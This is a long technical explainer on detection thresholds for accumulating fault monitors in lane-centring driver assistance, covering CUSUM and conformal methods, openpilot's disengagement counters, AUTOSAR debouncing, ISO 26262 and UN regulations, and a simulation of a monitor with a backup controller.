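The last column is a rough guide and may well be optimistic, because an error that keeps 90% of its size between readings fades within about a quarter of a second, while a gust or a banked stretch of road lasts much longer.

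Analysts often remove the correlation before monitoring. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) does this for readings from an aluminium smelter by predicting each reading from earlier ones and keeping only the difference. This makes the standard formula usable again, but it doesn't recover the missing information. After the first reading, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to only 0.1, against noise of 0.44. With the threshold set for one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the mean delay is again nearly six seconds.

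Large errors may also be more common than a normal distribution predicts. If the mismatch instead follows an exponential distribution, with independent readings, a standard deviation of one and the allowance still half a deviation above the mean, the threshold of 17.8 gives a false alarm about once an hour, a thousand times too often. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mixture of several normal distributions fits the errors in its driving data well. Designers can therefore use Siegmund's formula for a starting value, but they have to correct it using recorded driving.

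### From the hazard to a maximum delay

The second limit depends on the car and the road. Suppose a car on a straight road has 0.9 metres between its side and the lane line, and a fault adds a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Solving ½ × 0.5 × t² = 0.9 shows that the car reaches the line in 1.9 seconds. The monitor must detect the fault and the driver must respond within that time. Safety engineers call the time from a fault to the hazard it causes the fault-tolerant time interval.

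The driver has even less time than this, because the car is already moving sideways when the correction starts. If the driver can produce a net acceleration of 1 m/s² back towards the centre, the correction must begin within about 1.5 seconds to keep the car inside the line. With the 2.5-second reaction time that Chen and colleagues assumed, even an instant alarm would come too late, so changing the threshold can't solve the problem alone.

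That calculation assumes that the faulty steering continues until the driver acts, as it would during a warning or a soft disengagement. An immediate disengagement stops the faulty steering when the alarm sounds. If the alarm comes after 0.36 seconds, the car has moved 3 centimetres sideways and is drifting at 0.18 metres per second. On a straight road, it would take almost five more seconds to reach the line. If the alarm comes after a full second, the car would reach the line in another 1.3 seconds. For a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond, the alarm has to come within about 0.64 seconds of the fault.

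The delays in the table are averages, but a designer has to plan for slow cases. With independent errors and a threshold of 17.8, the delay has a standard deviation of about 0.12 seconds, so a slow alarm comes after about 0.6 seconds. That just meets the limit if the ordinary sideways acceleration error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², in which case this fault shifts the error by one standard deviation. With correlated errors, even the average delay of 5.7 seconds is far over the limit.

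In the earlier example of the motorway bend, immediate disengagement left the driver only about one second. A threshold that suits a straight road may therefore be dangerous in a bend, and some designers use a separate threshold for each driving mode.

### When no threshold satisfies both limits

With correlated errors, a threshold low enough to meet the 0.64-second limit would cause a false alarm every few seconds, so the designer has to change something other than the threshold.

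Improving the predictor helps most. If the monitor accounts for the slope of the road, for example, ordinary error shrinks while the fault stays the same size. By the same rough formula, cutting the standard deviation from 0.5 m/s² to a third of that would lengthen the time between false alarms to about 120 hours, with the delay still at 0.64 seconds. Cutting it to a quarter would make false alarms negligible. Because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the quality of the prediction, even a modest improvement can make an unusable monitor good. However, the formula is less reliable at such small standard deviations, and errors with heavier tails would cause more alarms.

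The system can also warn the driver before it aborts. Drivers can tolerate false warnings more often than false aborts, so the warning can have a lower threshold. Suppose a better predictor has halved the ordinary error. A warning limited to one false alarm per hour then comes after about 0.9 seconds on average, and an abort limited to one per 1,000 hours comes after about 1.6 seconds. This gives the driver about 0.7 seconds to look up before the abort, but the faulty steering continues during that time unless the system also lowers its maximum steering force when the warning begins.

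Tighter actuator limits make the fault develop more slowly. Halving the worst sideways acceleration error to 0.25 m/s² extends the 1.9 seconds to 2.7. To leave time for a detection delay of 0.36 seconds and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the error has to stay below about 0.22 m/s². Capping all sideways acceleration at that level would be useless at 30 metres per second, because the car could follow only bends with a radius of 4 kilometres or more. The cap would have to apply to the departure from the expected curve, or to how quickly the steering may change. If the expected curve comes from the same camera as the command, a cap on the departure won't limit the error from a misread lane line, because the curve and the command will both be wrong in the same way.

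A backup controller removes the driver's reaction time from the calculation, but it has to keep the lane well, which the backup in Chen and colleagues' simulations did not. If none of these changes is possible, the remaining choice is to restrict the assistance to roads where a driver would have more time.

### Calibration on fault-free driving

Real errors break the assumptions behind the formulas, so designers usually check candidate thresholds by replaying recordings of fault-free driving through the monitor and counting how often the total crosses each one. A gust that holds the total above a threshold for 50 readings counts as one false alarm, since the system would disengage only once.

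Verifying a low false-alarm rate is difficult because it requires so much driving. If false alarms occur at random, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. At 108 km/h, that is 324,000 kilometres. A software update that changes the prediction errors makes at least part of that evidence obsolete.

Extreme-value methods extrapolate from less driving. The analyst records the peak of each separate rise of the total, keeps the peaks above some high level, and fits a curve to how quickly they thin out. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that a peak exceeding the level u does so by more than x as

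(1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, the curve becomes the exponential exp(−x/β), which is the pattern that theory predicts for a CUSUM with independent, well-behaved errors.

If peaks above 8 occur once an hour and β = 0.87, a threshold of 14 gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours when ξ is zero. When ξ is 0.2, the same rate requires a threshold of 21. A few dozen recorded peaks cannot reliably distinguish the two values of ξ, so the extrapolated threshold is highly uncertain. The fit also reflects only the conditions in the recordings. If nobody drove over a steel bridge in a crosswind, the fit does not account for the errors that would occur there.

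The monitor's own settings can also make calibration go wrong. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested monitors for general forecasting software, including versions that kept learning the size of ordinary error as they ran. After a warm-up of 500 steps, the learned value was still settling, which caused a false alarm in all 60 simulated runs. Warm-ups of 2,000 and 5,000 steps produced no alarms. At 100 readings a second, even 5,000 steps take only 50 seconds, but ordinary driving conditions vary over much longer periods. Some monitors therefore recalibrate at each site.

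Han and colleagues also found that a predictor that keeps learning can adapt to a lasting change within one forecast period, so its errors return to normal while the fault continues. The errors of the original, frozen predictor stayed high. A car whose motion model adapts to worn tyres or a heavy load should therefore keep an unadapted copy of the model for the monitor, because the adapting model could also adjust to a slowly failing steering motor.

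### Tests that do not need the error distribution

Some newer methods give a false-alarm guarantee without a model of ordinary error. A conformal martingale, for example, uses only the rank of each mismatch among those seen so far. It computes p, the share of mismatches, including the newest, that are at least as large as the newest one, with ties broken at random. If the mismatches are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

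The monitor then makes imaginary bets that p will be small. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor such as 0.5/√p. A reading in the top 1% multiplies the stake by at least 5, and the smallest reading so far roughly halves it. In fault-free driving the factor averages exactly 1, so no betting strategy profits on average. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) states the resulting guarantee, known as Ville's inequality, that the chance of the stake ever reaching C is at most 1/C. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off in fault-free driving, however long the drive.

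That guarantee differs from a limit on the mean time to false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) points out that no detector can have both a finite mean time to false alarm and a chance below one of ever raising a false alarm. A monitor can also have a long mean time to false alarm and still raise many false alarms early in trips. If it raises one at once on half of all trips and after 2,000 hours on the others, the mean is 1,000 hours. The detectors proposed in the paper limit early false alarms, because the chance of one within the first m readings is at most m divided by the guaranteed mean. With a guaranteed mean of 1,000 hours, the chance of a false alarm on a one-hour trip is at most 0.1%.

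The simple betting scheme is too slow for a car. The factor averages 1, but the stake usually shrinks because most readings bring small losses and only a few bring large wins. With the factor 0.5/√p, an hour of fault-free driving typically shrinks the stake so much that, if a fault then put every reading at the edge of the top 1%, the stake would take about seven minutes to reach 20. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of such schemes can grow in proportion to the time before the fault. To reduce this delay, they start a new stake at every reading and combine the results, much as Page restarted Wald's test. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted version was about 350 times faster at detecting the latest faults they tried.

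With restarts, the delay for a guaranteed mean of γ readings before a false alarm approaches ln γ/K, the same rate as Lorden's lower bound. Older conformal versions of the CUSUM can need a delay of the order of √γ, which is about 19,000 readings, or more than three minutes, when γ is 1,000 hours of readings. For the same γ and a shift of one standard deviation, ln γ/K gives a delay of about 39 readings, close to the 36 from Siegmund's formula. This rate is a limit for large γ and late faults, so a real monitor that has to learn the error distribution would be slower.

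An e-detector generalises the idea. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define it as a non-negative quantity whose average at any stopping time is no larger than the average number of readings taken by then. If the monitor raises the alarm when the quantity reaches 360 million, then on average at least 360 million fault-free readings have passed, which is 1,000 hours. One way to build an e-detector for a mismatch between 0 and 1 is

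Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)(1 + λ(mₜ − μ)),

where μ is the highest average mismatch allowed in normal driving, and λ, between 0 and 1/μ, sets the size of the bet.

The guarantee adds little delay when the distributions are known. For the one-deviation shift, a CUSUM based on this kind of bound needs a threshold of ln(360 million) = 19.7 instead of 17.8, which adds four readings to the delay. Shin and colleagues warn that the bound can be very conservative for a CUSUM in less favourable cases. They recommend the version above, which adds up evidence from every starting time, because it detects changes faster at the same threshold.

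Shin and colleagues do not require independent or identically distributed readings, but the formula above does require the expected mismatch, given everything that came before, to stay below μ at every step. This is demanding because a large mismatch in the middle of a gust will probably be followed by another. The designer therefore has to set μ above the mismatch a gust produces, which makes the monitor much less sensitive to faults that produce smaller mismatches.

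Conformal methods have no such setting to adjust, and correlation breaks their guarantee. Han and colleagues showed this with forecasts that looked 96 steps ahead and were renewed at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. When each forecast had fresh, independent noise, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, consistent with its 5% guarantee. When they changed only the overlap, it raised a false alarm in 58 or 59 of 60. The forecasts of a car that predicts its path one second ahead, 100 times a second, overlap in the same way. Scoring only forecasts that do not overlap restored the guarantee in the controlled case, as long as the scoring rule was fixed and correct. For the car, this would mean one reading a second, so collecting 36 readings would take 36 seconds.

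Adaptive conformal prediction works with any distribution, but its guarantee is weaker. It widens or narrows the range around each prediction until the share of outcomes outside the range approaches a target. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict collisions of small race cars. The bound cited in the paper limits only the long-run average share of outcomes outside the range. With a target of 5% and a learning rate of 0.01, the bound allows up to 55% of outcomes to fall outside the range over 190 readings, the 1.9 seconds of the lane example.

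These guarantees cover only whether the readings differ from earlier ones, not whether the situation is dangerous. Lin and colleagues show the difference with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed gravity or the pole's length and mass, the motion often became very unlike anything in training, but the controller still kept the pole up. In such a case, a monitor can be statistically correct and still disengage the assistance unnecessarily.

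### How many aborts are justified

Most of a monitor's aborts can be false even if it looks accurate, because faults are rare. Suppose a car has one real fault per 1,000 hours, and the monitor detects 95% of faults in time but causes one false abort per 100 hours. Over 1,000 hours, it would average 0.95 justified aborts and 10 false ones, so only about 9% of aborts would be justified. A driver who uses the system for 300 hours a year would see about three aborts a year, but a justified one only every three or four years.

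Catching every fault would raise the share of aborts that are justified only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false aborts to one per 1,000 hours would raise it to almost half, and reducing them to one per 10,000 hours would raise it to about 90%. Each of these reductions adds 0.05 seconds of delay if errors are independent, but about 0.9 seconds with the correlated errors in the table, which may be more than the hazard allows.

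The share of aborts that are justified also falls as the car improves. If the fault rate drops to one per 10,000 hours and the threshold stays the same, fewer than 1% of aborts are justified. The driver then learns that an abort almost never indicates a fault, even though the monitor works as before.

### Weighing the two errors by cost

If a designer can put a price on each error, the threshold follows from minimising the expected cost per hour:

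J(h) = F/A(h) + λC·d(h).

The best threshold h minimizes the expected loss per hour, F/A(h) + λCd(h), where F is the loss from a false abort, A(h) the mean number of hours between false alarms, λ the number of faults per hour, C the loss from each second of delay during a fault, and d(h) the mean delay in seconds. If prediction errors are independent and a fault shifts them by one standard deviation, raising h by one unit adds 0.02 seconds to the delay and multiplies A by about 2.7. The loss is then lowest when A = F/(0.02λC). For example, if one second of delay is as bad as 50 false aborts and faults occur once per 1,000 hours, the best threshold gives an average of one false abort per 1,000 hours.

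The term C·d(h) treats every second of delay as equally harmful, which is a poor description of a lane departure. Delay does almost no harm until the car can no longer stay in its lane, and then it may kill someone. A more realistic term is the harm from a crash multiplied by the probability that detection and response together take too long. Calculating that probability requires the whole distribution of driver response times, not just the average.

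Factory models include more terms, such as the cost of looking for a fault that isn't there. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay minimise expected cost and detection delay together, subject to a minimum mean time to false alarm and a maximum delay. This gives a set of settings where neither cost nor delay can be reduced without increasing the other. This suits a car better than a single optimum because the two limits hold even if the cost estimates are wrong.

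The weak point is the values assigned to false alarms and missed alarms. In a factory, a false alarm takes up an inspector's time, which has a known cost. Some work on automated systems treats false alarms as harmless. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, justifies a one-sided measure of error on the grounds that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not". That is reasonable if the alarm switches to a reliable backup, but a false alarm is not safe when it disengages the assistance in a Level 2 car in a bend while the driver is looking at a phone.

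Suppose one undetected fault in ten leads to a crash and timely detection prevents all of those crashes. With the rates from the previous example, the monitor prevents 0.095 crashes per 1,000 hours and causes ten false aborts. If more than about one false abort in 105 leads to a crash, the car would be safer without the monitor. A tenfold error in estimating that probability could reverse the decision to install it. The probability depends on how often drivers are inattentive and how sharply the road is bending when the false abort occurs.

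## What production code, safety standards and regulations specify

openpilot, whose code is public, has no CUSUM. It counts how long a condition has lasted and acts when the count reaches a limit. The limits below are those of the 0.10 series, which comma.ai introduced in 2025 and described in its post *openpilot 0.10*. comma.ai changes such constants between releases, so a given car may run with different ones.

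### The four counters in openpilot

Each counter updates 100 times a second.

| Check | What it compares | Limit | Time needed | What lowers the count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (`mismatch_counter`) | openpilot's engaged state and the panda's permission | any disagreement | 200 updates (2 s), not necessarily in a row | only disengagement, which clears it | immediate disengagement |
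| Cruise (`cruise_mismatch_counter`) | the car's cruise state and openpilot's own | cruise on when it should be off | more than 6 s in a row | one update of agreement clears it | a logged event, no alert |
| Steering saturation (`sat_count`) | demanded and achieved sideways acceleration | demand above 1 m/s² and more than 1.2 times the achieved value, with steering output at its limit | 0.4 to 1 s at the output limit, depending on the car | falls as fast as it rises | warning, assistance continues |
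| Excessive acceleration | measured acceleration and fixed bounds | 6 m/s² sideways, 4 m/s² forwards, 7 m/s² braking | more than 0.25 s in a row | one update within bounds clears it | soft disengagement |

The engagement counter exists because the panda can withdraw permission while openpilot still registers itself as engaged. It must tolerate brief disagreements because the panda's status and the car's messages reach openpilot by different routes, and one can arrive first. While openpilot is engaged, the counter rises at every update without permission and never falls, so twenty disagreements of a tenth of a second each, spread over a long drive, have the same effect as one that lasts two seconds. openpilot raises the same event without waiting for the count if the panda has the wrong safety settings more than ten seconds after start-up, or if it stops receiving messages it should receive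 from the car.

The panda blocks openpilot's steering commands as soon as it withdraws permission, so two seconds is a long time to wait for an alert. In the motorway bend described earlier, a car that loses all its steering assistance reaches the lane line in about one second, a second before the counter would raise its alert. On some cars the alert may come sooner, because the car's own steering or braking controller registers a fault when openpilot's messages stop, and openpilot then disengages immediately.

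The cruise counter detects the opposite problem, a car that keeps its cruise control on when openpilot has disengaged. On cars where openpilot controls speed, the counter also increases whenever the car's own cruise control is active. It was meant to trigger the alert "openpilot failed to cancel cruise", but comma.ai's programmers have commented out the line for that alert. The counter still runs and leaves a record in the logs, but it doesn't affect the driver or the car.

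Steering saturation is the closest of the four to the comparison of commanded and achieved motion. Its counter, `sat_count`, rises when the steering output is at its limit, the car is travelling faster than 10 m/s and the driver is not steering. Otherwise it falls by the same step, and it cannot exceed its alarm level. openpilot warns only if the counter is at that level, the shortfall in the table is present and the driver has not steered for two seconds.

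In the bend, the system demanded 1.8 m/s² and the car achieved 1.62. The ratio is 1.11, so openpilot would give no warning however long the shortfall lasted. The ratio would exceed the limit only if the car achieved less than 1.5 m/s². A shortfall of 0.3 m/s² takes the car to the lane line in about 2.4 seconds, and the counter takes up between 0.4 and 1 second of that.

The demand in this comparison comes from the driving model, so the saturation check cannot detect when the model misreads the road. Before release 0.10, comma.ai stopped using a separate optimiser on the car to turn the model's predicted path into a steering command. Release 0.10 removed the optimiser from training too. That release also uses a live estimate of how long each car takes to respond to a steering command. Without such an estimate, a monitor that compares demand with response will count the ordinary delay as mismatch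 at the start of every bend.

The acceleration check compares measured acceleration with bounds set at twice the largest accelerations that openpilot may request, not with a prediction. It corrects the sideways reading for the slope of the road. To avoid false alarms, it ignores the first second of assisted steering after the driver lets go of the wheel, and it discards readings when the openpilot device's and the car's values for forward acceleration differ by 2 m/s² or more. At 30 metres per second, a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² corresponds to a bend with a radius of 150 metres, far tighter than those on a motorway. After a quarter of a second at this acceleration, a car would have moved 19 centimetres sideways and be drifting at 1.5 metres per second. The check can catch a violent failure, but it never counts an error of 5 m/s², however long it lasts.

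The 0.9-series event table already lists the other three events but not this check. comma.ai now treats the check as part of the core safety code. In *Safety*, the company tells people who publish modified versions of openpilot not to disable or weaken the excessive-actuation checks, and threatens to ban them and their users from its servers if they do.

### Checks that learn the car or judge the scene

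Another openpilot process estimates the steering ratio, the tyre stiffness and the offset of the steering-angle sensor from how the car responds to steering. If the car persistently turns less than predicted for a given steering angle, the estimates shift to account for the difference. When one of them leaves its plausible range, openpilot starts a soft disengagement. Each estimate therefore acts as an accumulator, because many small errors can together push it out of range.

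This method produced false alarms. On a long straight road, the car's motion contains almost no information about its steering ratio or tyre stiffness, so the filter's uncertainty kept growing. At the next bend, the filter gave too much weight to the new readings and the estimates jumped out of range. In release 0.8.13, comma.ai capped the filter's uncertainty.

The same release added the road's sideways slope to the vehicle model. According to comma.ai's measurements, this cut both the average and the spread of the car's deviation from its planned path in bends by nearly half. The release changed the controller, but the correction should also make a monitor that uses the same model more accurate, because a banked road would no longer look like a steering fault.

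openpilot also uses the driving model's estimate of the car's own speed. If the model is very uncertain about the speed while the car is moving, it probably cannot interpret the scene, and openpilot starts a soft disengagement. The message that prevents re-engagement displays the difference between measured and estimated speed. The trigger, however, is the model's uncertainty, so a confident but wrong estimate would pass.

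Most of the remaining soft disengagements concern timing and hardware. One occurs when a process sends nothing for ten times its normal interval, or when its average interval is more than 10% too long. Another occurs when the driving model drops more than 20% of camera frames. These checks can detect that the software is late, but not that its output is wrong.

### Immediate and soft disengagement

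openpilot assigns each event one or more types. An immediate-disable event takes effect at the next update, and a soft-disable event starts a three-second countdown. Many events also carry a no-entry type, which stops the driver from re-engaging while the cause persists.

The division roughly follows how much control openpilot still has. A steering fault, a lost connection to the car or a withdrawn permission leaves it unable to steer, so continuing for three seconds would not help. If the processor overheats or the camera is slow, openpilot can still steer for the moment. openpilot also uses soft disengagement when the driver opens a door or unbuckles the seatbelt.

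The soft and immediate alerts both normally display "TAKE CONTROL IMMEDIATELY", although only the soft alert gives the driver extra time. They differ in sound, priority and visual style. In the last half second of the countdown, openpilot replaces the soft alert with the immediate one. If a door is open or a seatbelt is unfastened, the message is "openpilot will disengage", which more accurately describes what is about to happen.

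Like a consecutive counter, the countdown handles intermittent faults poorly. If the fault disappears for one update, openpilot returns to its engaged state, and the next occurrence starts a new three-second countdown. A fault that disappears briefly every two seconds would therefore trigger repeated warnings but never disengagement. This may be acceptable for a camera that drops frames, because the driver at least receives the warnings.

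### Limits on each command, and the car's own counters

The panda checks every steering command independently of the counters. On Toyota cars, for example, it limits the requested torque, how much that torque may rise from one message to the next, and how far it may exceed the torque that the steering motor reports. It discards any command that breaks one of these limits, even the first.

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai says it added this layer after injection testing, in which engineers send chosen messages to a car to see how it reacts. It also tells developers to use only messages the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, because the car applies its own limits to those.

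Some of the car's limits are counters, which comma.ai has had to infer from outside. On Subaru cars, openpilot cuts the torque after the steering rate has stayed above 25 degrees per second for seven control messages, to avoid a fault in the car's steering unit. A programmer notes in the code that these numbers aren't exact. The real limit probably covers a longer period and depends on the total change in steering angle. On several makes, openpilot withdraws its steering request for about one message and then resumes. This works only if the interruption resets the car's count, so some production steering units seem to use consecutive counters.

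### What the software tests establish

Qodo, a software-testing company, hosts copies of comma.ai's tests with commentary. Its *Testing State Machine Transitions in openpilot Self-Driving System* includes a test that adds an immediate-disable event in every operating state and confirms that openpilot is disengaged after one update. Another test keeps a soft-disable event active and confirms that openpilot disengages only when the full countdown has run out.

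A third test is meant to confirm that a soft-disable event moves openpilot from any active state into the countdown. Because of how Python groups the terms in the check, the test compares states only when openpilot starts out disengaged, and it passes automatically for every other starting state. The countdown test covers the most common of these, a start from normal engagement, but not a start while the driver is overriding the system.

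The tests of individual car models check for the disagreement that the engagement counter measures. Qodo's *Validating Vehicle Model Safety Systems in openpilot* describes how the tests replay recorded messages through both openpilot and the panda's safety code, then compare the two readings of the accelerator, brake, cruise control and whether the car is moving. After a short warm-up, a single disagreement fails the test. The running system tolerates two seconds of disagreement, so the test is much stricter about parsing errors than the on-road monitor.

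On most cars whose own cruise control determines engagement, the test counts cases where the panda permits control although cruise is off. The running counter detects the reverse, where openpilot is engaged without the panda's permission. The first error could let commands through after the driver has cancelled, while the second leaves the driver without the steering they expect. The test exempts the brake signals of two Honda models, with a note to remove the exemption once the disagreement is resolved. Steering is on the list of signals still to add.

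Qodo describes a saturation test that runs the steering controller for 1,000 updates, or ten seconds of simulated time. That is long enough to show that saturation can be detected, but it only loosely checks a counter meant to fill in a second or less.

These tests all check the software's logic, but none measures whether a driver recovers after the alert or how often the counters trigger when nothing is wrong.

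### E-Gas and AUTOSAR

Carmakers used similar monitors long before lane centring. Once electronic throttles replaced the cable between pedal and engine, a software error alone could accelerate the car. A working group of German manufacturers responded with the E-Gas monitoring concept, which has three levels. The first controls the engine. The second calculates how much torque the driver's pedal position permits and compares it with the torque the engine is producing, estimated from signals such as air flow and fuel injection. The third uses a separate hardware module to check that the processor is calculating correctly.

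The second level raises a fault when

M_actual > M_permitted + tolerance

for longer than a debounce time, typically a few hundred milliseconds. Debouncing means requiring a condition to persist before accepting it as real. The comparison is one-sided because an engine that produces too little torque is rarely dangerous. If the fault persists, the system limits the throttle or cuts the fuel.

E-Gas is only a partial model for driver assistance. Cutting engine torque usually leaves the car in a safe condition, with the driver still steering, but cutting steering torque in a bend does not. The permitted engine torque is also easy to define, because the driver requests it with the pedal, which has two sensors to guard against a false reading. A lane-centring system has no such reference and must estimate the correct curve from the camera, which may be the faulty component.

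AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, defines debouncing as a configurable service. Its Diagnostic Event Manager receives a preliminary pass or fail from each check. In the counter-based version, a preliminary fail raises a count and a preliminary pass lowers it. The standard reports the count on a scale from −128 to 127. The fault is confirmed at 127, and the check passes at −128. Between those values the previous result stands, which gives the scheme the hysteresis described earlier.

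If the count changes by one at each reading, with 100 readings a second, a constant fault takes 1.27 seconds to confirm from zero. A fault that vanishes for one reading in every fifty takes 1.31 seconds. The designer can switch on a "jump down" option, which drops a positive count to zero at the first good reading, so that the same intermittent fault is never confirmed. The designer also decides whether the count freezes or resets while a check is suspended, for example because the driver is steering. Another AUTOSAR module can switch off functions that depend on a component with a confirmed fault.

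A time-based version requires the failure to last for a set period. Tessie, an independent app for Tesla owners, describes a Tesla alert that follows this pattern in *RCU_a031_PMstate2Counter*, though Tesla may not use AUTOSAR's software. One control unit in the Model Y numbers its messages in sequence so that the receiver can detect lost or repeated ones. The alert activates when the number has been wrong for more than 200 milliseconds and clears after 200 milliseconds of correct numbers. The driver sees no message, and Tessie reports the alert in fewer than 0.01% of cars.

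AUTOSAR standardises the arithmetic but leaves the steps, limits and times to the manufacturer, so a fully compliant monitor can still be far too slow for the fault it is meant to detect.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, sets the maximum time through the fault-tolerant time interval. Its 2018 edition measures this time from fault to hazard as if no safety mechanism acted. Detecting the fault and reaching a safe state must together fit within it:

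detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

Debouncing is part of the detection time. The standard sets no single value for the interval, so engineers derive it for each hazard from the vehicle's motion. In the earlier lane calculations, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond on a straight road required an alarm within 0.64 seconds of the fault, with immediate disengagement. If switching off the steering motor takes 0.1 seconds, 0.54 seconds remain for detection. A half-second debounce would just fit, but openpilot's two-second engagement counter would be too long.

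Whether this makes the counter too slow depends on what counts as a hazard. *Safety* derives two requirements from comma.ai's hazard analysis: the driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Neither requires the assistance to continue. If losing assistance is not hazardous, no interval applies to it, and two seconds is only inconvenient. The motorway bend is a strong objection, because losing assistance there is hazardous.

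ISO 26262 accounts for the driver with a controllability rating. The second-worst class covers situations that at least 90% of drivers can control, and the worst covers those that fewer can. A manufacturer can justify a good rating for lost steering assistance when drivers are holding the wheel, but the rating should be worse when they aren't. A monitor designed for hands-on driving may therefore need a shorter debounce time in a hands-off version of the same system.

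*Safety* describes openpilot as observing ISO 26262 guidelines, which is a weaker claim than independent certification. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. When a neural network misreads a lane line without malfunctioning, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by a function's limitations. A debounce time based on how hardware fails may be wrong for such errors.

### What regulators require

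The UN regulations and China's draft rules specify what the car must do when it detects a failure or an inattentive driver. Most of their time limits concern the driver, and they set no numerical threshold for accumulated prediction error.

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane keeping with hands on the wheel. If the driver lets go, the system must give a warning within 15 seconds, add a sound within 30, and switch off no later than 30 seconds after the sound begins. It must then sound an emergency signal for at least five seconds or until the driver takes the wheel. A system failure also requires a visual warning, but the regulation does not specify how large an error must be, or how long it must last, to count as a failure.

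One provision directly relevant to false aborts covers a car that reaches the system's steering limit and starts to cross the lane line with a front tyre. The system must avoid a sudden loss of support and keep assisting as far as possible while it warns the driver. When its saturation check triggers, openpilot likewise warns the driver and keeps steering. A monitor that disengaged immediately in response to the growing steering shortfall would cause the sudden loss of support that the provision says to avoid.

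UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers the broader class of driver control assistance systems. It requires these systems to detect failures that affect their safe operation, including blocked or misaligned sensors, and to end the affected assistance safely. The manufacturer defines what counts as safe in its safety concept, which an approval authority assesses. Later amendments allow the systems to do more, including starting manoeuvres themselves.

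UN Regulation 157 is only a comparison here because it applies to automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may stop supervising. When such a system asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving, and it normally may not begin an emergency stop until at least ten seconds after the request, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. This wait is more than three times as long as openpilot's soft countdown because a Level 3 driver is allowed to look elsewhere. The car must also have enough working equipment to keep driving during that period, which Level 2 cars generally lack.

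In September 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2. The ministry planned to apply the standard to new models from January 2027. The draft requires systems to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, issue warnings, and restrict drivers who ignore them. Its tests cover the behavior of the whole system, and it leaves the internal fault counters to the manufacturer. The final requirements may differ from the draft.

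Approval under the UN rules includes a practical test of failure handling. The authority can simulate a component fault, for instance by disconnecting a sensor or feeding in a false signal, and check that the car responds as the manufacturer's safety concept describes. This works well for abrupt failures, but gradual ones, such as a steering motor slowly losing a tenth of its strength, are much harder to cover. A few test drives on a track also cannot establish a false-abort rate of one per 1,000 hours.

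## Simulated driving: whether an accumulating monitor prevents crashes

In a simulator, researchers can let a fault run its course and count the crashes with and without a monitor, whereas an approval test has to end before anyone gets hurt. Chen and colleagues did this with openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator. Their CUSUM monitor switches control to a backup neural network instead of disengaging. The crash counts therefore depend on both the detector and the backup, and are weak evidence about handing control to a driver.

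### How the simulated cars crashed

In every run, Chen and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 50 mph (80 km/h) towards a slower vehicle that started 60 or 230 metres ahead. In four of the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead held its speed, sped up, slowed down or braked to a stop. In the other two, a vehicle cut in from the next lane, or the nearer of two vehicles ahead moved out of the lane. They ran each combination of scenario and starting distance ten times with a false distance to the vehicle ahead, ten times with a 3% error in the desired curvature, and ten times with both faults, for a total of 360 runs of up to 100 seconds each.

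With no safety mechanism active, all 360 runs ended in an accident. openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 fault-free runs. Ten of those 12 crashes happened in the scenario where the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop, after openpilot approached it too fast on a curve. A backup that imitates openpilot's normal driving would probably crash there too, so it was unlikely to prevent every accident.

The backup is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network designed for sequences, with two layers of 128 and 64 units. It always receives fault-free inputs. The table gives the share of accidents prevented by the backup, by emergency braking, and by a simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds.

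| Intervention | False distance | False curvature | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating monitor with LSTM backup | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Emergency braking, falsified data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |

Small differences in this table aren't meaningful, because each cell should represent only 120 runs. The gap between 40.0% and 40.8% is a single run. The 120 runs are also ten repeats of each of 12 set-ups, and repeats of the same set-up probably tend to end the same way. The 23.1% figure doesn't match any whole number of runs out of 120. It would fit 27 out of 117, so a few runs may be missing.

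The larger differences are harder to dismiss. For false distances, emergency braking with its own sensor prevented three times as many accidents as the monitor did, although both had fault-free data. For false curvature, emergency braking did as well as the monitor, even though only the monitor could steer. Emergency braking helped only because the car was also accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, so the brakes stopped it before it left the lane.

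### Forward collisions became lane departures

With false distances and no intervention, 99 runs (82.5%) ended in a forward collision and 21 (17.5%) in a lane departure or a collision with a vehicle to the side. With the monitor, forward collisions fell to 2 runs (1.7%), but lane departures and side collisions rose to 79 (65.8%).

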